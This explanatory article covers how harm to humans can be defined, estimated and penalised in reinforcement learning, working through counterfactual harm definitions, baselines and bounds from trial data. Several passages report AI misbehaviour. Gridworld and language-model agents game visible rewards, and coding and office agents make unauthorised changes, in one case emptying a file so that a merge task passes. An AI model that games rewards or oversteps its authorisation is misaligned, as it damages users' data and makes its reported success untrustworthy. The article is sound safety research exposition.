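# Specifying and learning penalties for harm to humans in reinforcement learning agents

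## What a harm penalty is and the parts it is built from

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. An agent (such as a robot, a program that recommends medical treatments, or a language model) acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent to make its total reward as large as possible. A harm penalty is an amount the designer subtracts from the reward when the agent hurts someone, or when a model predicts that the agent is about to.

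The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, builds from five pieces. There are states, which describe the situation the agent is in; actions, which it can take; probabilities that link each state and action to the next state; a reward for each pairing of state and action; and a discount factor, written γ, that sets how much later rewards count. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected value of

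r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. With γ at 0.99, a reward or penalty that arrives 200 steps late counts for about 13% of its face value.

In an invented example, a robot carries medicine to an older resident of a care home and must choose how fast to drive. Its state includes its own position and the resident's. A fast trip earns a reward of 10 and has a 0.002 probability of injuring the resident. A slow trip earns 8, because the medicine arrives later, and has an injury probability of 0.0002. The reward has no term for injury, so the robot learns to drive fast. Over 10,000 trips, the fast policy collects 20,000 more reward than the slow one and causes about 20 injuries instead of 2. Driving fast is the best policy for the reward the designer wrote, so the extra injuries result from that reward and not from a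 malfunction.

### Why an agent ignores what its reward leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives a well-known example of the problem, in which a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives every other aspect zero value, so even a tiny gain on the task justifies a large disruption elsewhere.

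Sometimes an agent can earn more reward by causing harm, which is a worse problem than indifference to harm. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) trained a simulated robot that shared a small grid with a randomly wandering cat. The robot earned 1 point for every step it stayed in operation, up to 500 steps. When the two collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. Harm to the robot ended the episode, and harm to the cat removed it from the grid. Only the cat could end the episode early, so removing it made the robot safe for the remaining steps. The robot trained on its own reward alone harmed the cat more often than robots whose training also counted an estimate of the cat's interests. A fixed penalty of 100 per harmed cat also reduced the harm.

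An experimenter needs a second score that the agent never receives to observe this kind of failure. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of small test worlds with a visible reward and a hidden performance measure. In the world built to test side effects, where careless moves can push a box into a corner permanently, two standard learning algorithms earned high reward but did poorly on the hidden measure. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models in text versions of the same worlds. Training smaller models directly on the visible reward widened the gap between the two scores. The gap was less pronounced in the box-pushing world, where GPT-5-mini scored 41 on the visible reward and 35 on the hidden measure before any such training, out of roughly 45 on each.

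Current commercial models do something similar in office and programming work. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 frontier models worked through 201 simulated office tasks and made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs. Among runs that reached the goal, the figure was still 12.8%. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that coding agents completed 95% of tasks, but only 37% without causing a specified piece of damage. In one task, the user wanted a script that merged two files and could run repeatedly without merging the same text twice. The agent achieved this by emptying the second file. The researchers built the benchmark by searching for small rewordings that led an agent into harm, so the 37% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. Both benchmarks also measure damage to data rather than to people. Neither result isolates the training reward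 as the cause, but both show that finishing a task is poor evidence that an agent did no harm.

### Where the problem comes from

The question is older than modern reinforcement learning. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, took Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being and tried to turn it into something a planning program could follow. They asked how to formalise "harm", how an agent could avoid it without too much computation, how to settle conflicts between harm and the agent's goals, and when an agent should stop a person from harming herself. In one of their scenarios, which would fit in a current benchmark, a software agent told to free up disk space deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up.

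Their answer was a list of conditions that the agent must never disturb, which took priority over the user's orders. This relied on a planner that had complete and correct knowledge of the starting situation and whose actions had fully predictable effects. A learning agent has neither, so it has to work with probabilities of harm and find a way to estimate them.

Exploration is itself dangerous. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, noted that most methods for exploring an unfamiliar environment assumed the agent could eventually get from any state to any other. This amounts to assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake, which isn't true of a helicopter that crashes. They proposed allowing only exploration from which the agent could still return to its starting point with a chosen probability. They were mainly worried about damage to machines,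 but the assumption seems even worse when a mistake could harm a person.

Safe reinforcement learning became its own field over the same period. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) traces the field's work on worst-case optimisation to Heger in 1994 and its work on explicit policy limits to Geibel and Wysotzki in 2005. After 2016, researchers studying side effects took a more general approach, penalising any large change to the environment. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans review these penalties in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) and find that important problems remain open.

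A harm penalty is narrower than an impact penalty. The narrower target makes sense because, as Amodei and colleagues noted, side effects are only a stand-in for what we care about, which is damage to other people's interests. If everyone likes a side effect, the agent has no reason to avoid it. However, a harm penalty requires someone to define harm to a person.

### The four parts

A working harm penalty needs a harm measure, a harm predictor, a way to put the prediction into the objective, and a test. These are separate pieces of work, often for different specialists, and each can fail while the others are fine.

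The harm measure is the rule that assigns an amount of harm to each outcome. For the medicine robot, it might simply assign 1 for any injury and 0 otherwise, or it might score a bruise lower than a broken hip. It also needs a baseline, because harm means being worse off than under some alternative (the idea behind counterfactual harm). *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) split side-effect penalties into a baseline and a measure of how far the outcome departs from it, and showed that a poor choice of either creates bad incentives. For example, if the care home penalises its robot for any difference between the corridor now and the corridor this morning, the robot can avoid a penalty by stopping residents from moving the chairs.

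The harm predictor estimates that measure from what the agent can observe, preferably before anyone gets hurt. In the example, it would take in speed, camera images and the corridor's layout and return about 0.002 for the fast trip. The example uses the true probabilities, but a real robot has only the predictor's estimates of them.

Next, the estimate has to affect what the agent learns. The simplest way is to subtract it:

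penalised reward = task reward − penalty weight × predicted harm

The penalty weight converts harm into units of reward. If the designer sets it at 2,000 per injury, the fast trip is worth 10 − 2,000 × 0.002 = 6 and the slow trip 8 − 2,000 × 0.0002 = 7.6, so the robot slows down. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines utility in a similar way, as the outcome minus a weight times the harm rate. The harm rate compares the chosen action with a reference action, which the designer fixes in advance or takes from a baseline policy. A designer who does not want to trade harm against reward can impose a constraint instead.

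The last part, the test, has to measure harm by some means other than the predictor that trained the agent. If the medicine robot's predictor fails to recognise people sitting on the floor, training lowers predicted injuries but leaves those people in as much danger as before, and a test that uses the same predictor still rates the robot safe. The same applies to language models. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which studies automated judges of whether a model's answers are safe, used two additional judges to score answers during training without contributing to the reward. One of them scored all 76,800 answers in each run. Its scores let the researchers distinguish two cases that look the same from the training judge's scores alone: either total harm falls and what remains is mostly harm that the training judge misses, or the model produces more of the harm that judge misses.

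### Why the predictor is usually learned

A few handwritten rules are enough for some machines. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter that overrides its policy and climbs whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance.

Designers can fail to foresee how an agent will harm people. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) uses this case to show how deployment reveals problems that designers missed. This one was discovered only after such vacuums had reached homes in Asia. A designer who assumes people sleep in beds will not write a rule about hair on the floor, and it is not obvious when a list of such rules would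 be complete.

Limited sensing is another obstacle. A robot may have no sensor that detects pain or fright. Saisubramanian and colleagues also distinguish observing a side effect from recognising it as one. For example, a robot can see the scratch it left on a wall but have no information that anybody minds. People can tell the robot what they mind, but their feedback is costly to collect and may come late or be biased. A late penalty is less effective because discounting shrinks it and because the agent has taken many other actions in between, which makes it harder to tell which one caused the harm. An accurate predictor avoids both problems by flagging the risky action when the agent takes it.

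Injuries are also rare, which makes it hard to learn from them directly. The medicine robot injures someone about once in 500 trips when it drives fast and about once in 5,000 when it drives slowly. Seeing ten injuries at each speed, which is still a small sample, would take around 55,000 trips and injure twenty people. No care home would agree to this, so the evidence has to come from other sources, such as near misses, simulations or human judgements of recorded trips. A learned predictor can use all of these. It may also carry over between jobs, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals but much the same reasons not to knock over furniture.

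If the designer skips the predictor and attaches an enormous penalty to actual harm, an agent that starts with no knowledge has to cause harm, or something close to it, before it can learn to avoid it. More worryingly, it may keep causing harm after that. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this approach in *Trial without Error*, using Atari games in which they declared certain outcomes catastrophic. In two of the games, the catastrophe rate settled at a low level above zero, even though the penalty exceeded anything the agent could win in an episode. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Once the agent had avoided the catastrophe for a while, it lost what it had learned and had to cause the catastrophe again.

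A learned model did better. A person watched the agent for four and a half hours and blocked catastrophic actions, and a classifier trained on those decisions then took over. It prevented every catastrophe in the two games where catastrophes were simple to recognise. In the third, where they were more varied, it cut the rate by a factor of 50. This is encouraging for learned predictors, but the classifier blocked actions as well as triggering a penalty, so the improvement was not due to prediction alone.

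### Injury, stress and loss of autonomy

Harm to people includes injury and stress. Injury is damage to the body, as when a machine catches someone's hair or knocks them down. Stress is psychological strain, which can occur without physical contact. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a car that swerved left and right several times to find its position in the lane, which can startle the driver or cause panic.

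A person loses autonomy when she can no longer act on her own choices, and preventing this loss often conflicts with preventing injury. Weld and Etzioni raised this conflict when they asked about people who harm themselves. With care robots, it arises every day. The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* argues that an older person can rationally prefer the risk of a fall to a life of heavy monitoring and insulation from danger, and that a robot meant to support independence must allow that choice. The medicine robot could cut its injury probability below 0.0002 by refusing to move until the resident sits down. A penalty that counted only injuries would favour this, even though she would spend part of every day sitting down on the robot's schedule.

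## Choosing the comparison that makes an outcome count as harm

If a resident falls while the medicine robot is passing, whether the robot harmed her depends on what would have happened otherwise. She may have been about to fall anyway, or she may have been steady until the robot startled her. A harm penalty needs a formula for such cases, and researchers disagree about which one to use. They argue mostly over medical examples, where a patient who dies after treatment may or may not have died without it.

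Most of the later debate uses an example from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022). A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments save 80% of patients, but according to the paper, doctors favour treatment 1 because it kills nobody who would have lived without it.

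The paper illustrates this with patients who vary in three independent traits. Half are robust enough to survive untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Under treatment 1, a patient dies only if she is resistant and not robust (0.4 × 0.5 = 20%). Under treatment 2, she dies only if she is allergic. These traits determine what would happen to each patient under every option. A real doctor couldn't observe all of these outcomes, since each patient experiences only one.

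### Harm as a shortfall from the baseline

Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as

harm = expected value of max(0, U(baseline outcome) − U(actual outcome))

where U is utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the person. Here it is 1 for survival and 0 for death. The expectation covers what the baseline would have led to for this same person in these same circumstances, given how she actually fared. Only the action changes, so an allergic patient stays allergic in the comparison. Taking the maximum with zero stops the people an action helped from cancelling out the people it hurt.

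If the baseline is no treatment, treatment 1 harms 0% of patients, because everyone who dies under it would have died untreated. Treatment 2 harms the patients who are both robust and allergic, who make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of all patients. The other allergic patients would have died of the disease anyway, so treatment 2 doesn't harm them.

Benefit is the mirror image of harm. Treatment 1 benefits 30% of patients (those who are neither robust nor resistant) and treatment 2 benefits 40%. Subtracting harm leaves 30% in both cases, which is the gap between the 80% who survive with treatment and the 50% who survive without it. Richens and colleagues prove that this always holds: expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the baseline. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. To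 make it more reluctant, they change the objective to

U − λ × harm

where λ is the penalty weight. The agent now needs 1 + λ units of benefit to justify each unit of harm. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1. Treatment 2 still beats no treatment, which scores 0.5, until λ passes 3.

### Harm as something the agent caused

This count excludes half the people whom treatment 2 kills, because the disease would have killed them too. That is hard to accept, since someone who poisons a dying man surely harms him. Philosophers call such cases preemption, because one cause produces the effect before another can.

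*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) handles preemption with a stricter account of causation. On its definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than some alternative action would have caused, and worse than a default utility, meaning the level of welfare the person could reasonably expect. Its test for causation lets us hold some facts as they actually were while changing the action. The disease did not kill the poisoned man. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the poison, he lives, so the poison caused his death.

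*Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three researchers, turns this into an amount:

harm = max(0, min(default utility, U(alternative outcome)) − U(actual outcome))

The harm of an action is the largest value this takes over all the alternatives that pass the causal test. The version revised in 2026 applies this definition to the two treatments, with recovery as the default. Treatment 2 causes every death that follows it, so it harms 20% of patients. Treatment 1 never kills anyone, but it counts as causing a death that another choice would have prevented. Of the 20% of patients who die under treatment 1, four in five are not allergic to treatment 2 and would have survived on it, so treatment 1 harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of patients. The other 4% die whatever the doctor does.

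Treatment 1 has a harm of 16% only because treatment 2 is available. If the hospital stopped stocking treatment 2, that harm would fall to zero, although nothing would change for the patients who take treatment 1. Richens and colleagues point out that comparing with the best available option may suit a doctor who can tell which patient needs which drug, but it isn't how medicine usually describes a drug's harms.

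Richens and colleagues deal with preemption differently, by leaving out some of the routes through which an action has its effects. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have. They compare this with a world in which Alice does not steal the clubs and Eve still stays away, so Alice's theft counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues object that whoever builds the model can pick the routes that give the desired answer. Richens and colleagues reply with a counterexample in which an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One sniper would have shot the soldier during a rescue, and another shoots him because there is no rescue. The soldier dies either way, but the stricter test allows us to hold fixed that the first sniper never fired, so the officer's decision counts as harm.

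Both objections seem fair, but the shortfall definition is more practical for training an agent. Computing harm under the stricter definition means searching over alternative actions and over sets of facts to hold fixed, which takes too long in large models. Beckers and colleagues expect most real cases to involve few variables, but training requires computing the penalty repeatedly, often for actions that vary continuously, such as a dose or a speed.

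### Comparing averages only

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, set out a third definition, which they call interventionist. An action harms a patient if

expected U under the action < expected U under the alternative

for people who share her relevant known features. There is no need to ask what would have happened to the same person. Both treatments raise survival from 50% to 80%, so neither is harmful, and there is nothing to choose between them.

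Sarvet and Stensrud draw their argument from medical ethics. When outcomes are uncertain, a doctor's duty to avoid harm is usually a duty to meet a standard of due care. Trials often show that two treatments are equally good on average. Some patients will do worse on one than they would have on the other, but a doctor who prescribes either has met the standard. Sarvet and Stensrud also question why harm should weigh more than benefit, since a doctor saves one life either by withholding a drug from someone it would kill or by giving it to someone it would save.

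Their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) disputes the claim that averages can miss harm. The causal inference researchers Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl had described a hypothetical drug that lowers deaths among men by 28 percentage points overall. By combining trial data with records of what patients chose for themselves, they calculated that 21% of all men would die if they took the drug but live if they didn't. Sarvet and Stensrud split the same data by whether each man would have chosen the drug. They found that it lowers deaths by 70 points among men who would have chosen it and raises them by 70 points among the rest. Averages within these groups therefore reveal the harm and show which men should not get the drug. Sarvet and Stensrud also prove that, for a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, the two approaches always agree on whether such combined data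 imply any harm.

This is a good reason to give a harm predictor features that separate the people who will be hurt from everyone else. If a blood test revealed the allergy, treatment 2 would count as harming allergic patients under all three definitions. But agreement on whether harm exists does not settle which treatment to choose. Without the blood test, an agent that gives harm extra weight picks treatment 1, and one that compares averages is indifferent.

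### Why an objective based only on outcomes can fail

Subtracting extra points whenever a patient dies after treatment 2 would avoid the problem in this example, but Richens and colleagues show that this approach can't work everywhere. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Ordinary rewards in reinforcement learning and reward models trained on human feedback are both factual. They prove that for any factual objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which the agent can maximise its objective by causing needless harm. Harm is needless if another action would have caused less of it with at least as much expected utility. Retraining the agent in the new environment doesn't help if the objective stays the same.

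Two hospitals illustrate the idea of the proof. In the first, the treatments work as described above. In the second, the mechanisms are swapped, so treatment 1 kills the 20% of patients who are allergic to it, and treatment 2 leaves the patients it can't cure to the disease. Both treatments save 80% of patients in both hospitals, so a factual objective gives each treatment the same score in both. If it favours treatment 1, it selects the harmful treatment in the second hospital, if it favours treatment 2, it does so in the first, and if it is indifferent, it permits the harmful treatment in both. Maximising U − λ × harm avoids needless harm in every environment, for any positive λ.

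The theorem applies when there is a baseline and at least two other actions whose possible outcomes overlap, so that the best result of each is better than the worst result of the others. Most real decisions satisfy this. The condition for the harm-penalised objective's guarantee is harder to meet, because the agent must know the correct causal model of its new environment. An agent that still used the first hospital's model in the second would make the mistake the penalty was meant to prevent. The theorem establishes only that a bad shift exists, not how likely it is. If hospitals recorded allergic reactions as a cause of death, a factual objective could penalise those deaths and do well in both hospitals. Some other shift would still make it fail, but hospitals might never encounter that shift.

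Richens and colleagues also compare harm aversion with risk aversion. Alice invests $80 and expects to get back $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give back her $80. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies by 20, which turns a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. A risk-averse assistant maximises expected return minus a multiple of the variance. It never chooses the guaranteed $10, but scales the investment up when the weight on variance is low and cancels it when the weight is high. The extra $10 doesn't reduce the variance, and the variance penalty doesn't distinguish the market's swings from losses the assistant caused.

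A harm-averse assistant that uses Alice's untouched investment as its baseline never cancels. It takes the free $10 if the penalty weight λ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies her investment by 20, as the reckless assistant does, because the expected gain of $1,900 outweighs the penalty for an expected harm of about $158. So the right definition of harm gives Alice little protection if λ is too low.

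The paper's other test uses a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials, with a dose of zero as the baseline. "Harm" here means only that a patient's symptoms improve less than they would have without the drug, so side effects don't count. Lowering the dose from the one with the greatest average effect can cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the effect. With λ at 100, the best dose falls from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. However, the amounts of harm are tiny. The model's published parameters imply an expected harm of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. The result shows that seeking the last bit of average effect can multiply expected harm, but not that patients on standard doses suffer much harm that a lower dose would prevent.

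### When pairwise comparisons run in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, raise a different problem, which appears once there are more than two options. They describe a hypothetical group of patients with latent tuberculosis and rank six outcomes, from death (1) to a full cure without side effects (6):

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
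| No treatment | Death (1), for 1/6 of patients | Latent tuberculosis (4), for 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), for 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5), for 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), for 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6), for 1/6 |

Suppose a clinic switches to a new option whenever the switch helps at least as many patients as it harms. Strong antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off than no treatment, so the clinic adopts them. Weak antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 better off than strong ones, so the clinic switches to those. The clinic has followed its rule at each step, but it now harms most patients compared with where it started, because between 2/3 and 5/6 of them would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics.

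The circle arises because the rule counts people and ignores how much each one gains or loses, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding nausea. Any penalty based on the harm rate, the share of people an action leaves worse off, has this problem. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* also defines a harm value, the expected size of the loss, but develops its main method for the rate. A designer could prevent a circle by measuring every action against the same fixed reference, which gives each action a single score, but a bruise would still count as much as a broken hip.

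The objection fails against the magnitude-weighted version from Richens and colleagues, under which an agent should switch options only if the gain in expected utility is at least λ times the expected harm of switching. Harm is never negative, so no permitted switch can lower expected utility, and a series of permitted switches can't lead to an option worse than the first. If the rule permits switching from a first option to a second and from the second to a third, it also permits switching directly from the first to the third, because a person can't lose more in the direct switch than the sum of what she loses at each step. These results assume one utility scale and one value of λ throughout.

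Using magnitudes creates a different problem because the agent can get stuck with its starting option. If we use the ranks from 1 to 6 as utilities, all three options average 3.5, and every switch harms someone. Any positive weight λ on harm then favours whichever option the agent takes as its baseline. Three clinics with identical patients and values could each refuse to adopt the others' options because each uses its own as the baseline.

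Someone also has to choose how much utility each outcome gets. Sawant and Stensrud give two utility tables that both respect the ranking of outcomes, but one puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, while the other reverses the order of treatments. They prefer the interventionist definition because it can't rank treatments in a circle, but its result depends just as much on the utility table.

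### Choosing the baseline

For the two treatments, the choice of comparison matters more than the choice between treatments. The table applies the shortfall formula with each option in turn as the baseline, and then the causal definition with recovery as the default:

| Option | Harm if the baseline is no treatment | Harm if the baseline is treatment 1 | Harm if the baseline is treatment 2 | Harm under Beckers and colleagues' definition |
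|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 30% | 40% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 16% | 0% | 20% |

If nobody was obliged to build a machine, the obvious baseline for judging its harm is what would have happened if it had done nothing. Beckers and colleagues object that this baseline counts treating nobody as harmless. They are right, and an agent that only minimised harm could leave everyone untreated. An agent that maximises U − λ × harm still loses utility when it leaves people untreated, so the objection matters mainly when λ is large.

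Usual practice is a better baseline where people are owed something. Richens and colleagues contrast a bystander who doesn't treat a patient with a doctor who fails to give the treatment that guidelines require. The patient dies in both cases. The doctor harmed the patient, because the natural baseline for her is giving the required treatment. The natural baseline for the bystander is no treatment, so he did no harm, although he may still deserve blame.

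The weakness of using usual practice as the baseline is that following it never counts as harmful. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the standard medication to a patient who then has a rare and severe allergic reaction. Compared with the standard medication, the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues answer that anyone asking about the harm of the drug itself should compare it with no treatment. That works for judging a case afterwards, but it is less useful to someone writing a training objective, who has to choose the baseline before knowing which cases will come up.

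The designers of the medicine robot face the same choice of baseline. If the baseline is a robot that stays parked, every injury the medicine robot causes counts as harm, but late medicine doesn't, because a parked robot delivers nothing. If the care home already runs its robots fast and takes that as the baseline, injuries from the fast trip no longer count as harm, but the slow trip's delay does. The designers could instead use a policy they have chosen for its safety, such as driving slowly. Fast driving then counts as harmful and a modest delay doesn't. This seems the most sensible choice for the robot, though it makes the penalty only as good as the designers' idea of safety. A robot that drives slowly would be assigned zero harm, even though slow driving still injures about one person in 5,000 trips.

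Choosing a default utility requires a similar judgement. Beckers and colleagues consider a patient choosing between a medication that keeps her stable, with a utility of 0.5, and surgery that will probably cure her but might kill her. If the default is full health, the medication is the more harmful option, because it leaves her far below the default. If she has lived with the medication for years and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm and only the surgery risks harm.

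Two parties can also disagree about which alternatives the agent had. In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it within eight seconds. Its rules allow the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence instead of alerting him, and he is mildly injured. Compared with doing nothing, which would have injured him severely, the car helped him. Bob replies that it should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. If he is right and alerting him is the baseline, the car harmed him. No formula can settle this, but stating the baseline makes the disagreement between Bob and the manufacturer explicit.

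An agent that makes a series of decisions also needs a rule for when to apply the baseline. For treatment policies, Richens and colleagues suggest a penalty that compares each action with what the standard treatment rules would have prescribed at that step. This penalty can miss delayed harm. Suppose a drug slowly damages a patient's kidneys. On the day she takes it, she is no worse off than she would have been on the standard drug. By the time her kidneys fail, the comparison starts from a patient whose kidneys are already damaged, so the standard drug would do no better for her. The penalty therefore omits the damage unless the reward at the earlier step already reflected it.

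### Adding up harm to several people

The simplest way to combine harm to different people is to add it up. Beckers and colleagues argue that even this can improve on adding up utility, if the defaults are right. In a standard thought experiment, a hospital could kill a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. Killing him maximises total utility. If the default for all six people is that their present condition runs its course, killing him harms one person and leaving him alone harms nobody. But if the default for the five patients is survival, leaving him alone harms five people, so killing him causes less total harm.

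A sum also doesn't reflect who gets hurt. If the medicine robot injures two people a year, the total is the same whether the risk falls evenly on all the residents or almost entirely on the few who like to sit on the floor. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a fixed penalty whenever the average harm to some group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set margin. The designer has to list the groups in advance, and may not think to include people who sit on the floor. Because the penalty is fixed, an agent that reduces an unfair burden still incurs all of it if the burden stays above the margin.

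Small risks to many people are harder still. The philosopher Alastair Norcross described three outcomes that seem to form another circle. One premature death seems worse than five million moderate headaches. Five million headaches seem worse than five million people each taking a one-in-a-million risk of death, since people readily drive to a pharmacy for headache pills. But exposing five million people to that same risk from poisonous gas seems worse than one death. Beckers and colleagues explain this by probability weighting, in which people treat some small probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. People round the risk of driving down to zero because it is familiar, and exaggerate the risk of poisonous gas because it is new and frightening. On this account there is no circle, because people are judging two different risks.

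It is plausible that people treat very small probabilities as zero. Beckers and colleagues also show how to build weights that do this into a measure of expected harm, where they become dangerous. In their example, a self-driving car that travels at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on each trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance. Most people would still prefer the faster car, and a weight that treats both probabilities as zero reproduces their preference. But a manufacturer is choosing for every trip its cars will make. Over ten million trips, the faster setting would kill about ten people and the slower one about five, yet a penalty that rounds each risk down to zero would choose the faster setting.

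## Estimating harm when the alternative outcome is never seen

In the two-treatment example, we knew every patient's traits, so we could count the people treatment 2 killed who would otherwise have lived. A hospital doesn't have this information. The best evidence it could collect is a randomised trial, which randomly assigns patients to treatment or no treatment and compares survival in the two groups. The hospital could not work out how many people the treatment harmed even from a perfect trial with millions of patients.

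### What a trial leaves open

A trial of either treatment would find that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive treated. Let h be the share of patients who would live without treatment but die with it. The two survival rates then determine the size of every other group:

| Without treatment | With treatment | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | Dies | h |
| Lives | Lives | 50% − h |
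| Dies | Dies | 20% − h |
| Dies | Lives | 30% + h |

No share can be negative, so h lies between 0% and 20%, and every value in that range fits the trial equally well. Treatment 1 has an h of 0% and treatment 2 has an h of 10%, but their trials would look the same. Enrolling more patients would make the estimates of the 50% and the 80% more precise, but it wouldn't narrow the range for h. As *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, a trial doesn't reveal which treated and untreated outcomes belong to the same person. The share of patients harmed can also be large. In an example from *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), treatment raises survival from 40% to 60% in each of two groups of patients, but it harms nobody in one group and 30% of the other.

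Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out the general case. Let p₀ and p₁ be the survival rates without and with treatment among people who share the same recorded features. The fraction harmed is then

at least the average of max(0, p₀ − p₁)

at most the average of min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

where the averages run over everyone in the population. Kallus proves that no method can get a tighter range from the same data without further assumptions. The range shrinks to a single number only if, for practically everyone the treatment decision affects, their features make the outcome certain under at least one of the two options.

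A blood test for the allergy to treatment 2 would meet this condition. Allergic patients make up 20% of all patients, and treatment 2 lowers their survival rate from 50% to 0%, so the lower and upper limits on the probability of harm are both 50% for this group. Everyone else survives treatment 2, so it harms none of them. The range for all patients together shrinks from 0–20% to exactly 10%.

Real features are rarely this informative, but they can still prove that harm exists. Kallus reanalysed a French experiment that offered unemployed people standard benefits, publicly run counselling or privately run counselling. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. Without personal features, the data were consistent with the switch harming nobody. When Kallus included these features, the lower limit on the share of people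 harmed rose above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people must have been worse off. The method can't identify those people individually, only groups who do worse on average.

An agent that already picks the best option for each recognisable group is harder to check. Kallus shows that for such a policy, the lower bound on the share of people who would have done better with the other option is always zero. The data can therefore never prove that the policy gave anyone the worse option, and they can almost never rule it out.

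### Assuming a correlation

To get a single number instead of a range, a designer has to assume how each person's two outcomes are related. For treatment 2, the correct assumption is independence, which gives the true harm of 10%. For treatment 1, the correct assumption is that both outcomes rank patients in the same order, so anyone who would live untreated also lives with treatment, and the true harm is zero. *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) shows that this ranking assumption is enough to calculate quantities that depend on both outcomes, and derives bounds for cases where it may not hold. If the designer instead applied the ranking assumption to treatment 2, the calculated harm would be zero, and if they assumed independence for treatment 1, it would be 10%, and the trial couldn't reveal either mistake.

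*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds such an assumption into a training method for outcomes measured on a continuous scale. It supposes that the outcomes of an action and of a reference action follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ. The share of people the action leaves worse off is then

harm rate = Φ((m₀ − m₁) / s), where s² = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average outcomes of the action and the reference action for people in the same state, σ₁ and σ₀ are their standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Everything except ρ can be estimated from data.

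The estimated harm rate depends heavily on ρ, the correlation between the outcomes with and without the action. Suppose an action raises the average outcome from 5 to 6, and the standard deviation is 2 in both cases. The harm rate is 36% if ρ is 0, 31% if ρ is 0.5, 13% if ρ is 0.9 and zero if ρ is 1. The paper recommends trying a range of values, because ρ can't be determined from any amount of data that shows only one of the two outcomes for each case.

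Training has two stages and uses only existing records. First, the algorithm estimates the averages and standard deviations by regression, calculates a harm rate for each recorded action, and subtracts the resulting penalty from the recorded outcome. The second stage is fitted Q-iteration, a standard method for learning a policy from stored data. It learns to predict the total future score of each action in each state by repeatedly fitting a function to the adjusted outcome plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The final policy picks the action with the highest predicted score. For this method to work, the records must include every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and its result. If doctors gave stronger drugs to patients who looked ill, and nobody recorded how they looked, the estimated averages would be wrong whatever the value of ρ.

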